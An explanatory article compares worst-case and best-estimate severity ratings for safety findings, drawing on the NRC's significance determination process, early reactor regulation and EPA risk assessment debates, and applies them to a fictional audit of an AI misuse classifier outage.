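# Worst-case and best-estimate severity ratings for AI safety findings under deep uncertainty

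## What a severity rating does, and why uncertainty forces a choice

A severity rating, or significance rating, is a level on a fixed scale that an inspector or auditor gives to a safety failure. The level determines how much oversight follows. A low rating may lead only to a repair, and a high one to months of extra inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's commercial reactors, has used such a system since 2000. Auditors of AI developers face the same task with far less information. They can often establish that a safeguard failed, but not how much harm the failure made likely.

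Deep uncertainty means that people lack a trusted model of a risk or cannot agree on the probabilities to put into one. Someone still has to assign a severity rating. One method, conservative bounding, is to rate the failure at its plausible worst case by choosing high-risk values for whatever is uncertain. The alternative, best-estimate rating, is to use the most realistic assumptions available without deliberately leaning high or low. The two methods can give the same failure different ratings, so the choice between them can change the response that the organisation at fault faces.

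### From a failure to a finding

The NRC does not rate every fault at a nuclear plant. *Issue Screening* (2026), a chapter of the manual that its inspectors follow, starts with a "performance deficiency", which is an operator's failure to meet a regulatory requirement or a standard it set for itself, where the operator could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding. Operators must also correct minor violations, but the NRC does not rate them.

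For the NRC, a finding is the operator's deficient conduct, not the broken equipment. The NRC's chapter on ratings, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), gives the example of a safety pump that does not work. The failed pump is a "degraded condition", and the finding is the operator's failure to develop an adequate maintenance procedure, which led to that condition. The NRC rates the finding by the risk that the failed pump added. If a pump breaks even though the operator did everything it should, there is no finding to rate. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) treats such a breakage as part of the baseline risk of any large, complex industrial facility.

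The idea can be applied to AI with little difficulty. A finding is a documented failure by a plant operator or an AI developer to meet a safety duty, whether an inspector, an auditor or the organisation itself discovers it.

### What each colour sets in motion

The NRC's scale has four colours. For findings about reactor safety, the colour depends mainly on ΔCDF, the increase in core damage frequency that the finding caused over the plant's usual level. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated yearly frequency of accidents that damage a reactor's fuel. The estimate comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each.

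| Rating | ΔCDF per year | Significance | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | very low | Routine inspection; the operator corrects the problem |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | low | An extra inspection, unless the operator found the problem itself |
| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | moderate | A broader inspection, with an independent check of how far the problem extends |
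| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | high | The most extensive inspection, and a meeting with the Commission |

A ΔCDF of 10⁻⁶ a year corresponds to one additional core damage accident in a million years of operation. Each boundary is ten times higher than the one below it. The NRC has a parallel set of thresholds, each ten times lower, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early. A Red rating marks a decline in performance that may come with an unacceptable loss of safety margin. Even a Red rating does not mean that an accident took place, and enough margin may remain to protect the public.

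The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) contains the Action Matrix, a table that turns ratings into responses. After a White finding, inspectors review the operator's own analysis of the causes. After a Yellow finding, the operator must also determine whether weaknesses in its safety culture contributed. After one Red finding or several Yellow ones, the NRC expects the operator to obtain a third-party assessment of its safety culture and to meet the Commission, normally within six months. The plant then stays under heightened oversight until the NRC verifies that the operator has met its written commitments, and the agency may consider ordering a shutdown. In May 2026 the NRC revised the criteria for entering these steps, according to its *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), so older descriptions of the matrix are out of date.

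Severity ratings are meant to guide oversight, not to punish harm done. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) says that security findings are rated to identify declining performance early enough for oversight to increase before performance becomes unacceptable. The NRC also reminds its analysts that a rating is meant to determine what action the staff should take. A rating can therefore serve its purpose without being an exact measurement, provided that it falls in the right band.

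### How a missing date can change the colour

A degraded condition raises a plant's risk only while it lasts. The NRC calls this period the exposure time, and it includes any repair time during which the equipment could not do its job. The NRC treats the year's CDF as a weighted average of the risk with the fault and the risk without it. If *f* is the fraction of the year for which the fault lasted, then:

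CDF for the year = *f* × CDF with the fault + (1 − *f*) × baseline CDF

Subtracting the baseline leaves the increase:

ΔCDF = *f* × (CDF with the fault − baseline CDF)

Take an imaginary plant with a baseline CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which rises to 8 × 10⁻⁵ when a certain pump is out of service. The pump passed a test 73 days ago and fails one today because of poor maintenance. Nobody knows when it broke. (Repair time is left out here to keep the sums short.)

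Two analysts with the same plant, model and evidence can rate the finding differently. An analyst who uses conservative bounding assumes that the pump broke just after the earlier test. The exposure time is then 73 days, or one fifth of a year, so ΔCDF is 0.2 × 6 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the finding is Yellow. An analyst who makes a best estimate may assume that the pump was equally likely to break on any of those 73 days. The average exposure time is then 36.5 days, so ΔCDF is 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the finding is White.

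"Best estimate" can mean either the median, which the true risk is equally likely to exceed or fall below, or the mean, which is the probability-weighted average. The two are equal in the pump example. But if there is a small chance of a very high value, the mean can be far above the median, and two analysts who both claim to be realistic may then assign different colours.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

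The pump example contains two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the plant loses its outside power supply during the 73 days is a matter of chance, and more study of the plant would not tell anyone on which day it will happen. Specialists call this aleatory uncertainty, and a PRA represents it with frequencies and probabilities. The date the pump broke, by contrast, is a fixed fact that nobody recorded, and a good enough log would have shown it. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge like this is called epistemic.

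NRC guidance divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in a model, such as how often a type of pump fails to start. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model represents the plant properly, for instance in how it treats operators' mistakes. Completeness uncertainty concerns accident paths that the analysis has left out. The NRC also counts bounding analyses as a form of completeness uncertainty, since an analyst who uses a simple bound has left part of the detailed work undone.

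Choosing between the two rating methods mostly means choosing how to handle epistemic uncertainty. A frequency already accounts for chance, but it doesn't account for a missing date or an accident path that nobody thought of, so the analyst has to make an assumption about these.

Waiting for better evidence only partly solves the problem. The NRC aims to issue final ratings within 255 days of identifying a potentially significant finding, using the best information available at the time, and its staff do not need proof of every assumption. The NRC accepts more uncertainty in a rating than in a licensing decision because a finding concerns past conduct that the operator has usually corrected already, whereas a licence can affect risk for the rest of the plant's life. The agency has also found that further rounds of analysis are often not worth the effort.

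The NRC intends the colour bands to be wide enough that assumptions can vary without changing the result. This works well when an estimate is near the middle of a band and only modestly uncertain. It works less well for a finding near a boundary, as with the pump, and hardly at all when analysts cannot place the risk within a factor of a hundred.

### What a reactor risk model supplies

The pump calculation was possible only because somebody had already built a model of the plant. A PRA starts from initiating events, such as the loss of off-site power or the main feedwater supply, and follows what happens if the equipment meant to cope with them fails. It includes failure probabilities for that equipment and accounts for the time the equipment normally spends in maintenance. All the sequences that matter for CDF end in core damage, so an analyst can express the risk from a faulty pump and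 from a faulty generator in the same unit.

Analysts can also use the model to rate a close call. Suppose that poor maintenance caused an initiating event, but the remaining safety systems worked. The NRC has analysts set the frequency of that event to 1, because it happened, mark as failed whatever equipment failed during it, and set the frequencies of all other initiating events to zero. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage, and analysts subtract the baseline probability. Because the rating is based on this difference, a plant can be rated worse than Green even if its core was not damaged.

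The NRC calls these models approximations and wants its staff to use them as "thinking frameworks", with every influential assumption open to challenge. For findings that the quantitative tools cannot easily estimate, the agency has a separate procedure with qualitative criteria, based on its *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*. That procedure is the exception in the nuclear field, but AI findings may normally need one like it.

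### A classifier that was off for nine days

In a fictional case, auditors visit the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. The developer protects the model's interface with a misuse classifier, a program that checks user traffic for signs of dangerous use, such as a request for help with a weapon. The auditors find that the classifier was off for part of the traffic for nine days. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the gap.

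In the NRC's terms, the inactive classifier is the degraded condition, and the finding is the developer's lapse that switched it off or let it stay off. The auditors have a firm exposure time, which the pump analysts lacked, but they don't have most of what a PRA would add.

There is no tested list of the sequences of events that could lead from the gap to harm. For harm to occur, someone would have had to want dangerous help, reach the unprotected part of the traffic, get an answer worth more than what they could find elsewhere, and then act on it. Each step could happen in many ways, and two auditors might draw up quite different lists.

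There is no useful failure record either. Engineers can learn about a pump from the history of similar pumps, but the auditors have no comparable history of classifier outages and their consequences. Even a good record would be an uncertain guide because, unlike a pump, a person with bad intentions may keep testing an interface until something gets through.

The auditors also have no agreed equivalent of core damage. They could count any dangerous answer as the bad outcome, or only an answer that someone used in an attempted attack, or only an attack that hurt people. The estimated frequency will differ greatly depending on which they choose, and until they choose, they cannot say what their scale measures.

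This case, like the pump, involves both chance and lack of knowledge. Before the outage, whether a malicious user would turn up during those nine days was partly a matter of chance. Now that the outage is over, either someone exploited the gap or nobody did, but which of these happened is unknown. Logs might reduce that uncertainty, but even complete logs would not show what a user did with an answer.

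### Two ways to be wrong

Over-rating a finding means giving it a higher significance than its true risk warrants, and under-rating means giving it a lower one. The pump example shows how the two methods distribute these errors. Suppose the date of the breakage later became known. With the figures above, the pump would have deserved a Green rating if it broke in the last six days before the failed test, White if it broke between six and about 61 days before, and Yellow if it broke earlier than that.

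If all dates were equally likely, the best-estimate rating of White would be correct three times in four. It would under-rate the finding one time in six and over-rate it one time in twelve. The bounding rating of Yellow would never under-rate the finding, but it would over-rate it five times in six. NRC guidance forbids staff to bias a judgement conservatively merely because it is uncertain, so they would lean towards White. A regulator that feared a missed Yellow much more than a wasted inspection could reasonably prefer the bounding rating.

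Nobody can calculate such odds for the classifier, because nobody knows the probabilities they depend on. The auditors can still be wrong in either direction. If they assume that a capable attacker found the gap when in fact nobody did, the developer may spend weeks investigating a harmless outage while other problems wait. If they assume that the gap went unnoticed when in fact somebody used it, they may dismiss the only warning they will get.

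## How worst-case rating works, and how caution compounds

An auditor who has no odds can still produce a rating by conservative bounding. The auditor lists the uncertain factors that affect the risk, sets each to a high value, combines them in whatever model or rough formula is available, and rates the result.

The pump example had only one uncertain factor, the date of the breakage, but most analyses have several. Suppose the analysts also don't know how often the plant would need the pump, or how likely the operators would be to fail to start a substitute by hand, and that ΔCDF is proportional to both. The best estimate of ΔCDF was 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is White. Assuming the longest exposure time doubles that figure. If an analyst also sets each of the other two factors at three times its best estimate, ΔCDF is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 times the original estimate, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This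 moves the finding up two colours, to Red, even though none of the three assumptions is outlandish.

Bounding is attractive because the analyst only has to judge how bad things could plausibly be, without assigning a probability to each possible value. People who disagree about the most likely value can sometimes agree on a ceiling. Bounding can also save work. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for British nuclear operators by the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, gives the example of a collection of sealed radioactive sources. It recommends treating every source as though it were the most radioactive one if this causes no difficulty, because a single calculation then covers them all.

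Caution is most useful near what engineers call a cliff edge, where a slightly worse value causes a different kind of accident. For example, a tank of radioactive liquid may be manageable at its average activity but heat itself at the top of the range. An analyst who used only the average would miss every accident that starts with that heating.

### How high is high enough

The method depends on what counts as a high value, and even good data may not settle that. The Forum describes 10,000 consignments of waste with a mean radioactivity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq). One consignment in ten exceeds 2.0 GBq, one in a hundred exceeds 3.4 GBq, and the highest so far contained 29 GBq. An analyst who wants a cautious figure for the next consignment could defend any of the last three numbers, which are roughly 7, 11 and 97 times the mean. British companies have used both the one-in-ten and the one-in-a-hundred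 values. An analyst who uses the highest value so far may have to redo the calculation if the next batch of samples exceeds it.

The Forum also distinguishes conservative values from worst-case ones. A conservative value lies on the safe side of the best estimate, such as an assessed radiation dose of 60 millisieverts for a worker when the best estimate is 15. A worst-case value is one that no credible outcome could exceed. British regulators expect design analysis to use conservative estimates of consequences but don't ask for the worst case.

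The auditors of the misuse classifier have no measurements to choose from. If they assume the worst at every step from the outage to harm, an attack is certain and the finding gets the top rating. But under the same assumptions, an outage of nine minutes would also get the top rating. To rate the two outages differently, they have to decide what is plausible, such as how many capable attackers might be active in a given week, and they have little evidence for that.

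### The maximum credible accident and WASH-740

American regulators turned to bounding when they had little experience with reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975. When its staff judged reactor proposals in the 1960s, they assumed "the worst probable conditions" for any accident they considered and required backup equipment for the systems that would have to cope with it (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*).

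When an operator proposed a site, the AEC wanted to see the consequences of a "maximum credible accident", the worst one that experts thought could really happen. To bound what could happen inside the containment building around the reactor, applicants generally assumed that much of the core melted. They also assumed that the building held and leaked only a little, and then calculated the radiation doses that people nearby would receive.

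One government study dropped that assumption. For the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), known as WASH-740, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical 500-megawatt (thermal) reactor. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) explains that in the severe case the reactor lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The researchers estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, from the Environment & Society Portal, also gives the study's figure of 43,000 injuries. It calls this a maximum credible accident, though it was far worse than the one that applicants analysed for their sites.

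Congress had asked for the study while preparing a law on insurance for reactor accidents. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor. The AEC at first opposed any fixed ceiling on the government's share, because nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage. Congress settled on $500 million, which Walker and Wellock call rather arbitrary. The total cover of $560 million was less than a twelfth of the property damage estimated in WASH-740. The study had shown how bad an accident could be, but legislators also needed to know how likely one was.

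The AEC asked experts for their opinions and reported a probability of about one in a million per reactor each year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update. The estimated consequences were worse because reactors had grown, and the AEC tried to put them in context by estimating how likely they were. One contractor, working from very little data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ranged from one in a hundred million years to one in ten thousand trillion. The staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

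That disagreement makes a large difference to the expected number of deaths. An accident that kills 3,400 people and happens once in a million reactor-years causes an average of 0.0034 deaths per reactor per year. If it happened once in 500 reactor-years, the average would be almost seven. A worst-case study cannot help a reader choose between these figures. When the AEC commissioned a new study in 1972, its adviser Stephen Hanauer wanted it to include probabilities, because a study of consequences alone would be "another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified".

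A worst case also covers only the accidents that somebody has thought of. In 1966 experts reviewing two large proposed reactors realised that a molten core might break through the containment, which the AEC had treated as the last independent barrier. The accident that applicants had analysed as the worst credible one was therefore not the worst. At about the same time, General Electric argued that the AEC's list of severe accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. General Electric built reactors and had a commercial interest in looser containment rules, but Wellock considers it right on this point.

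### Appendix K

Once the AEC could no longer count on containment, its case for safety rested heavily on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho let the water escape from an electrically heated model core and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the coolant ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and Walker and Wellock warn that it differed from a real plant in many other ways. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods analysts used to predict such accidents.

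The AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling in January 1972 and issued new rules in 1974. The rules required that the calculated temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel not exceed 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C. For this calculation, Appendix K of the rules required operators to assume that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, that radioactive decay after shutdown gave off 20 per cent more heat than the standard curve of the time, and that the most damaging single failure had struck the emergency cooling equipment. For pressurised-water reactors, they also had to assume that any emergency water injected while steam could still sweep it out of the break was lost, as had happened in Idaho.

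An operator whose plant stayed below the limit under all these assumptions had shown that there was a safety margin, but not how large it was. By 1988, many more experiments had indicated that the Appendix K method greatly overstated temperatures, and the NRC amended its rules. Operators may still use Appendix K, or they may calculate the temperature realistically if they also estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability that the plant will stay within the limits. NRC guidance accepts a probability of 95 per cent. Operators who use the realistic calculation still add caution, but they add it once, at the end, as a margin that anyone can inspect.

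The Forum reports that one British operator routinely calculated radiation doses from accidents using both worst-case and best-estimate assumptions. For doses from material taken into the body, the worst-case results were about 200 times higher. When the operator reviewed its best estimates, it found that they too contained many cautious assumptions, and it judged them conservative enough on their own.

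Early regulators mostly used bounding to test designs, as in Appendix K and the maximum credible accident, and not to rate inspection findings. Their experience is therefore only a partial guide for auditors. A design just has to meet its limit, so if it passes under pessimistic assumptions, the designer need not know the true temperature. But any overstatement in a significance rating can move the finding into a higher band. The Forum similarly wants conservative assumptions when operators test a plant against a set list of faults, but best estimates in probabilistic analysis. The NRC likewise adopted a policy of realism in risk analysis in 1995.

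### How caution multiplies

Bounding drew its sharpest criticism in environmental regulation. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidelines for cancer risk assessment that aimed at a "plausible upper bound" instead of a best estimate. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that the agency's analysts made a long series of cautious choices and that the officials who wrote the regulations usually saw only the final number.

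To estimate emissions, the EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and it once assumed that industry would use new dyes for 40 years, when such dyes typically lasted less than a third as long. To estimate exposure, it assumed a person who spent a whole life at the most polluted spot and never went indoors. Its analysts then had to infer the effects of tiny doses from those of enormous ones, usually in rats or mice. They used data from the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. They converted animal doses to human doses by surface area, which for mice gave a risk about 13 times higher than converting by body weight. Finally, they used an upper confidence limit instead of the best-fitting value, which typically multiplied the result by another two or three.

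Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated the combined effect with an example. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. If the factors instead tend to rise and fall together, the expected risk is higher than the product of their expected values, so the overstatement is smaller.

On the NRC's scale, a 32-fold overstatement would raise every White finding to at least Yellow, and any with a true ΔCDF above about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to Red. Four doublings, a factor of 16, would still raise every White or Yellow finding by at least one colour.

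The EPA's work on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, shows that such compounding is plausible. In the late 1970s the agency prioritized factories making maleic anhydride using emission figures about five times its later estimate. Industry critics argued that it had also overstated the concentrations around the factories by more than half. Two of the EPA's own analysts thought its estimate of how readily benzene causes cancer was four times too high. If all these corrections were right and the errors entered one calculation, the resulting estimate would have been about 30 times too high. But the critics may have been wrong, and the industry had a reason to argue for lower estimates.

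For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried just two values for each of three factors. Their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. If the factors contributed equally, each multiplied the estimate by about 33. Nobody could say which combination was right, but an analyst following the EPA's usual procedure would have reported the highest estimate.

When several factors each have the same chance of error, their product has a different one. In the Forum's example of an accidental release, three inputs are each ten times worse than the best estimate, so the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high. To gauge how extreme that is, suppose that the three factors are independent and that each has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding ten times its median. Suppose also that each follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve on which a factor is as likely to exceed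 ten times its median as to fall below a tenth of it. These assumptions give the following results.

| How the analyst combines the three factors | Result, as a multiple of the median dose |
|---|---|
| Median of the combined dose | 1 |
| Mean of the combined dose | 19 |
| Value with a 5 per cent chance of being too low | 54 |
| Two factors at their high values, one at its mean | 266 |
| All three factors at their high values | 1,000 |

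If an analyst accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in each factor, the true dose would exceed the calculated one only about once in 450 cases, rather than roughly once in 20 as the analyst might expect. With five such factors, it would do so about once in 8,500 cases.

The Forum's remedy is generally to use high values for two inputs and means for the rest. In this example, that still overshoots the 5 per cent level by a factor of about five. One high value would give 71, much closer to 54. The right number of high values depends on how many factors there are and how uncertain each one is, so the Forum's rule is best treated as a rough correction.

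### Reversed rankings

If every estimate were too high by the same factor, a regulator could still rank the risks correctly, although fixed thresholds would produce too many high ratings. Nichols and Zeckhauser's more serious objection is that the degree of overstatement differs from one risk to another. In their example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten, so B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who acts on these numbers will mistakenly control B first. If the two are substitutes, such as competing pesticides, banning B will also lead people to use more of A.

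The same thing can happen to inspection findings. Suppose finding A truly adds 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year to a plant's CDF and finding B adds 2 × 10⁻⁶, so both should be rated White. With the same unequal caution, A is estimated at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and stays White, while B is estimated at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and becomes Yellow. The operator then faces a broader inspection over the less serious finding.

Analysts who use worst-case estimates find it hard to avoid overstating some risks more than others, because they can overstate a risk more when less is known about it. In the 1980s, a factor-of-two difference between estimates of how many deaths air bags would prevent seemed large, whereas estimates for cancer-causing chemicals routinely differed by a factor of 100. More research can make the bias worse. If analysts always use results from the most sensitive species, testing another species can raise the estimate but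 never lower it.

*The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (Richard Belzer, 1991) describes how the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration used five mathematical models to estimate workers' cancer risk from cadmium, a toxic metal. At exposures near the agency's proposed limit, two models gave a lifetime risk of about one in 1,000, which policymakers often consider unacceptable, and two gave almost no risk. None of the five had better biological support than the others. Belzer worked for the White House office that reviews other agencies' regulations, and he was arguing its side of a dispute with them. Even so, the case shows how much a rating can depend on the choice of model when there is little evidence.

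Among AI findings, the classifier outage would be especially prone to this kind of inflation. Auditors might know much more about another failure, such as a filter that missed a measured share of dangerous requests. If they rated both at their plausible worst cases, they could rate the outage as more severe simply because they know less about it.

### Lead and benzene

Nichols and Zeckhauser tested their argument on the EPA's 1985 decision to tighten its limit on lead in petrol. The EPA estimated that a sharp reduction would spare 150,000 children potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease among middle-aged men. The estimated benefits were at least three times the costs. Opponents replied that petrol with less lead was likely to contain more benzene.

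The EPA had estimated the two risks in very different ways. For benzene, its analysts started with the risk to workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million and projected it in a straight line down to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. They then applied the result to the whole US population. For lead, they counted only effects that researchers had observed at or near the levels people were exposed to. They left out possible harm to children from lead below the official danger level, although many studies suggested it. Their estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data were for that group.

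Anyone comparing the two estimates was therefore weighing a cautious figure for benzene against a restrained one for lead, but the comparison did not block the lead rule. Even the cautious benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations, and further analysis indicated that the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions overall. Some drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded, which ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned the exhaust. With less lead in petrol, more converters would keep working.

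In this case, the two risks were assessed with unequal caution, but this did not lead to a bad decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge this and attribute it partly to luck. If the two risks had been closer in size, the difference in method could have decided the outcome.

### Finkel's defence of caution

Adam Finkel, a risk researcher at the institute Resources for the Future, replied to the critics of conservatism in an article adapted from his 1989 journal paper. He granted that worst cases differ in plausibility and that this can distort priorities. His example was the standard assumption that someone lives at the fence of a chemical plant, always downwind. That may be nearly true at one plant, while nobody lives near the fence at another. But he thought the critics had exaggerated the implications.

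Finkel's main argument was that they had confused how unlikely a high value is with how much it matters. Many uncertain quantities are skewed to the right, meaning their rare high values lie much further from the middle than their low ones. His example was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded it. Somebody who used the average to estimate the level in a randomly chosen home would be too high about four times in five. The average would still be correct, because the few very high readings pull it up.

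The argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an estimate merely because the true value is probably lower. In the table above, the mean is 19 times the median, so an estimate that looked inflated next to the median might be about right. The argument is a weaker reply to Nichols and Zeckhauser, who proposed the mean as the remedy and measured their 32-fold overstatement against it. The mean already accounts for skewness, and the result in the table with all three factors at their high values is still more than 50 times the mean.

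Finkel also distinguished careless assumptions from prudent ones. He saw little reason to keep a worst-case assumption about exposure if better data could easily refute it. But he defended using the upper confidence limit, because a small experiment may by chance produce fewer tumours than the true risk usually would. If five rats in a group of 50 develop tumours, the best estimate of the risk at that dose is one in ten. Finkel called this only weak evidence against a risk several times larger, but that overstates the uncertainty. If the true risk were two in ten, five or fewer tumours would appear in about one experiment in twenty. If it were three in ten, they would appear in fewer than one in a thousand. The true risk could therefore plausibly be about twice the best estimate, but not much more. The risks at lower doses and in other species are more uncertain, because the tumour count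 provides little evidence about them.

He next argued that critics who listed every exaggerated factor tended to forget the factors that analysts had left out. Analysts commonly ignored the chemical vapors that people inhale from hot shower water. They also treated all people as equally sensitive to carcinogens, like inbred laboratory rodents. Such omissions bias an estimate low, so the caution elsewhere might only offset them.

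This is probably the best reason to lean high when rating AI findings, for which completeness uncertainty is severe. An auditor who has found two ways to exploit a broken safeguard may well have missed a third. But nobody knows whether the margin matches what was missed. A tenfold margin is too large if the missing path adds little risk, and too small if that path carries most of it. The Forum also warns that analysts may point to the same margin each time an unexpected problem turns up, without noticing that earlier problems have already used it up.

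Finkel had some evidence that the EPA's methods inflated risk less than critics claimed. For about two dozen substances with reasonably reliable data on both animals and people, one group found that cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer rates observed in humans. Other studies found that models of air and water pollution often predicted concentrations that were too low, especially over complicated terrain. But two dozen substances is a small sample. Estimates that agree fairly well on average can also have large errors for individual substances, and those errors are what distort a ranking.

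His solution was to report the whole range of possible risks, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. Officials could then decide openly how cautious to be. For example, the EPA had lowered its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of nine. An analysis by government scientists indicated that an estimate with only a 5 per cent chance of being too low might have required raising the old figure by half. If the EPA had stated the uncertainty, it could have defended either number as a policy choice. Auditors of AI developers could rarely calculate such a range today, but they could report a high and a central estimate side by side.

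### Signs of too much caution

The Forum published its guide because it thought that British safety cases, the documents in which operators argue that their plants are safe, tended to be too conservative. According to the guide, an overly conservative safety case may be larger, more complex and more expensive than expected. It may identify many shortcomings, or require many safety measures, when a similar or more hazardous plant elsewhere needed few. The people responsible for the plant may also not believe the analysis, and an inflated result can make them trust the analysts less. The Forum cautions that each symptom can have other causes. For example, a safety case may list many shortcomings because the plant has many.

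In one of its examples, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out whenever the level was dangerous. Staff tested the system by bringing fuel up the ramp, and the door still opened. The interlock was working properly, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trigger it.

Other mistakes of this kind can add to the danger. If an analysis calls for more inspection and maintenance than the real risk warrants, the workers who do it may receive significant radiation doses over the years. An over-cautious safety case can also delay the dismantling of an old plant, which leaves the hazard in place for longer. In another of the Forum's examples, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The tank ran too cold, so the operator shut down two coils.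 Nobody considered that an idle coil might leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed out past the shielding when somebody reopened the coil. A later review found the problem before any harm occurred.

These examples come from an industry that saves money when requirements are lighter, and the Forum chose them to make a point. The Forum also includes mistakes in the other direction. The writer of one safety case learned that a building had had two fires in the past ten years, argued that the operator had since taken steps to prevent more, and assumed one fire in 10,000 years, a rate 2,000 times lower than the building's record. If the new precautions had achieved nothing, this assumption would have more than cancelled three tenfold margins elsewhere in the calculation.

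## How best-estimate rating works, and which estimate is "best"

Best-estimate rating replaces the high values of conservative bounding with realistic ones. The NRC has detailed rules for doing this. But using realistic values doesn't by itself determine which number to report when the true risk could lie anywhere in a wide range.

### The 1995 policy

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, both major investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to supplement the older methods of safety analysis. In August 1995, the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a general policy on PRA, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*.

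Under the policy, risk analysis that supports a regulatory decision should be "as realistic as practicable", and the public should be able to review the data behind it. The commissioners also told their staff to use probabilistic risk assessment to reduce unnecessary conservatism in existing requirements.

They answered people who thought risk estimates too uncertain to use by arguing that uncertainty comes from the limits of knowledge, so it affects every approach to regulation. Earlier regulators had dealt with it by imposing requirements that they hoped were conservative. PRA showed analysts some of the gaps in knowledge and helped them judge which ones mattered. This argument is good for the factors that a model includes, but weaker for accident paths that nobody has modeled.

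The NRC received 17 letters about its draft. One commenter feared that the policy favoured deregulation, and another that it would add a new layer of rules. The commissioners replied that PRA could support new requirements as well as the removal of old ones. In principle it can, since a realistic estimate can show that a rule is too weak. But the first commenter had a point, because the policy called for reducing excess conservatism and had no matching instruction about excess optimism.

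The commissioners also admitted that PRA methods were not fully developed for harmful actions by operators or for the influence of management. The classifier outage started with a lapse inside an organisation, so it is the kind of failure that PRA then handled worst.

In the same document, the commissioners declined to use PRA results to define the severity levels for enforcement. The NRC continued to judge violations by their actual consequences, potential consequences and regulatory significance. In March 1999, its staff described a probabilistic method for rating inspection findings by colour. The agency keeps these colour ratings separate from its enforcement levels.

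### The realism rule

The 2021 edition of the NRC technical basis applies the policy to individual judgements by requiring staff to have observable reasons for each one. Uncertainty in both directions is not such a reason, so the analysts in the pump example could not assume the earliest possible breakage just to be safe. They could use an early date if, for example, vibration records suggested that the pump had failed early.

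Analysts also may not offset one suspected error with another. If they think a model understates how often operators make mistakes, they should correct that figure rather than inflate a pump's failure rate to compensate. This conflicts with Finkel's defence of the EPA, which held that caution in one part of an estimate made up for omissions elsewhere. The NRC's approach is easier to check because a reader can examine each assumption separately. But analysts can correct an error only if they know roughly where it is, so the rule helps little when the model leaves out an accident path.

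As an exception, an analyst may set a factor to its highest-risk value to show that the factor does not affect the rating, as long as the analyst documents this purpose. The best estimate for the pump was 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is White. If the highest-risk value of a disputed factor raised this to 9 × 10⁻⁶, the finding would still be White and the analysts could stop arguing about that factor. If it raised the estimate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow, they would have to settle on a realistic value.

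If the NRC's own model and the operator's give different results, staff should understand the main cause of the difference before choosing between them. Neither taking the higher figure to be safe nor averaging the two would meet this standard.

NRC staff must justify any rating above Green, but they should clear a finding at the first stage only if they are highly confident that its significance is very low. A finding can therefore be too uncertain either to clear or to rate above Green. Qualified risk analysts then evaluate it in detail. In the meantime, the NRC can issue a preliminary rating of "greater than Green" without naming a colour.

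AI auditors could adopt the same provisional label, but they may have no model to replace it with later. If they also had to justify every rating above the lowest, they would find it harder to give high severity ratings to a developer with poor records than to one with good records. An auditing scheme that copied this rule would probably need to separately require developers to keep the relevant evidence.

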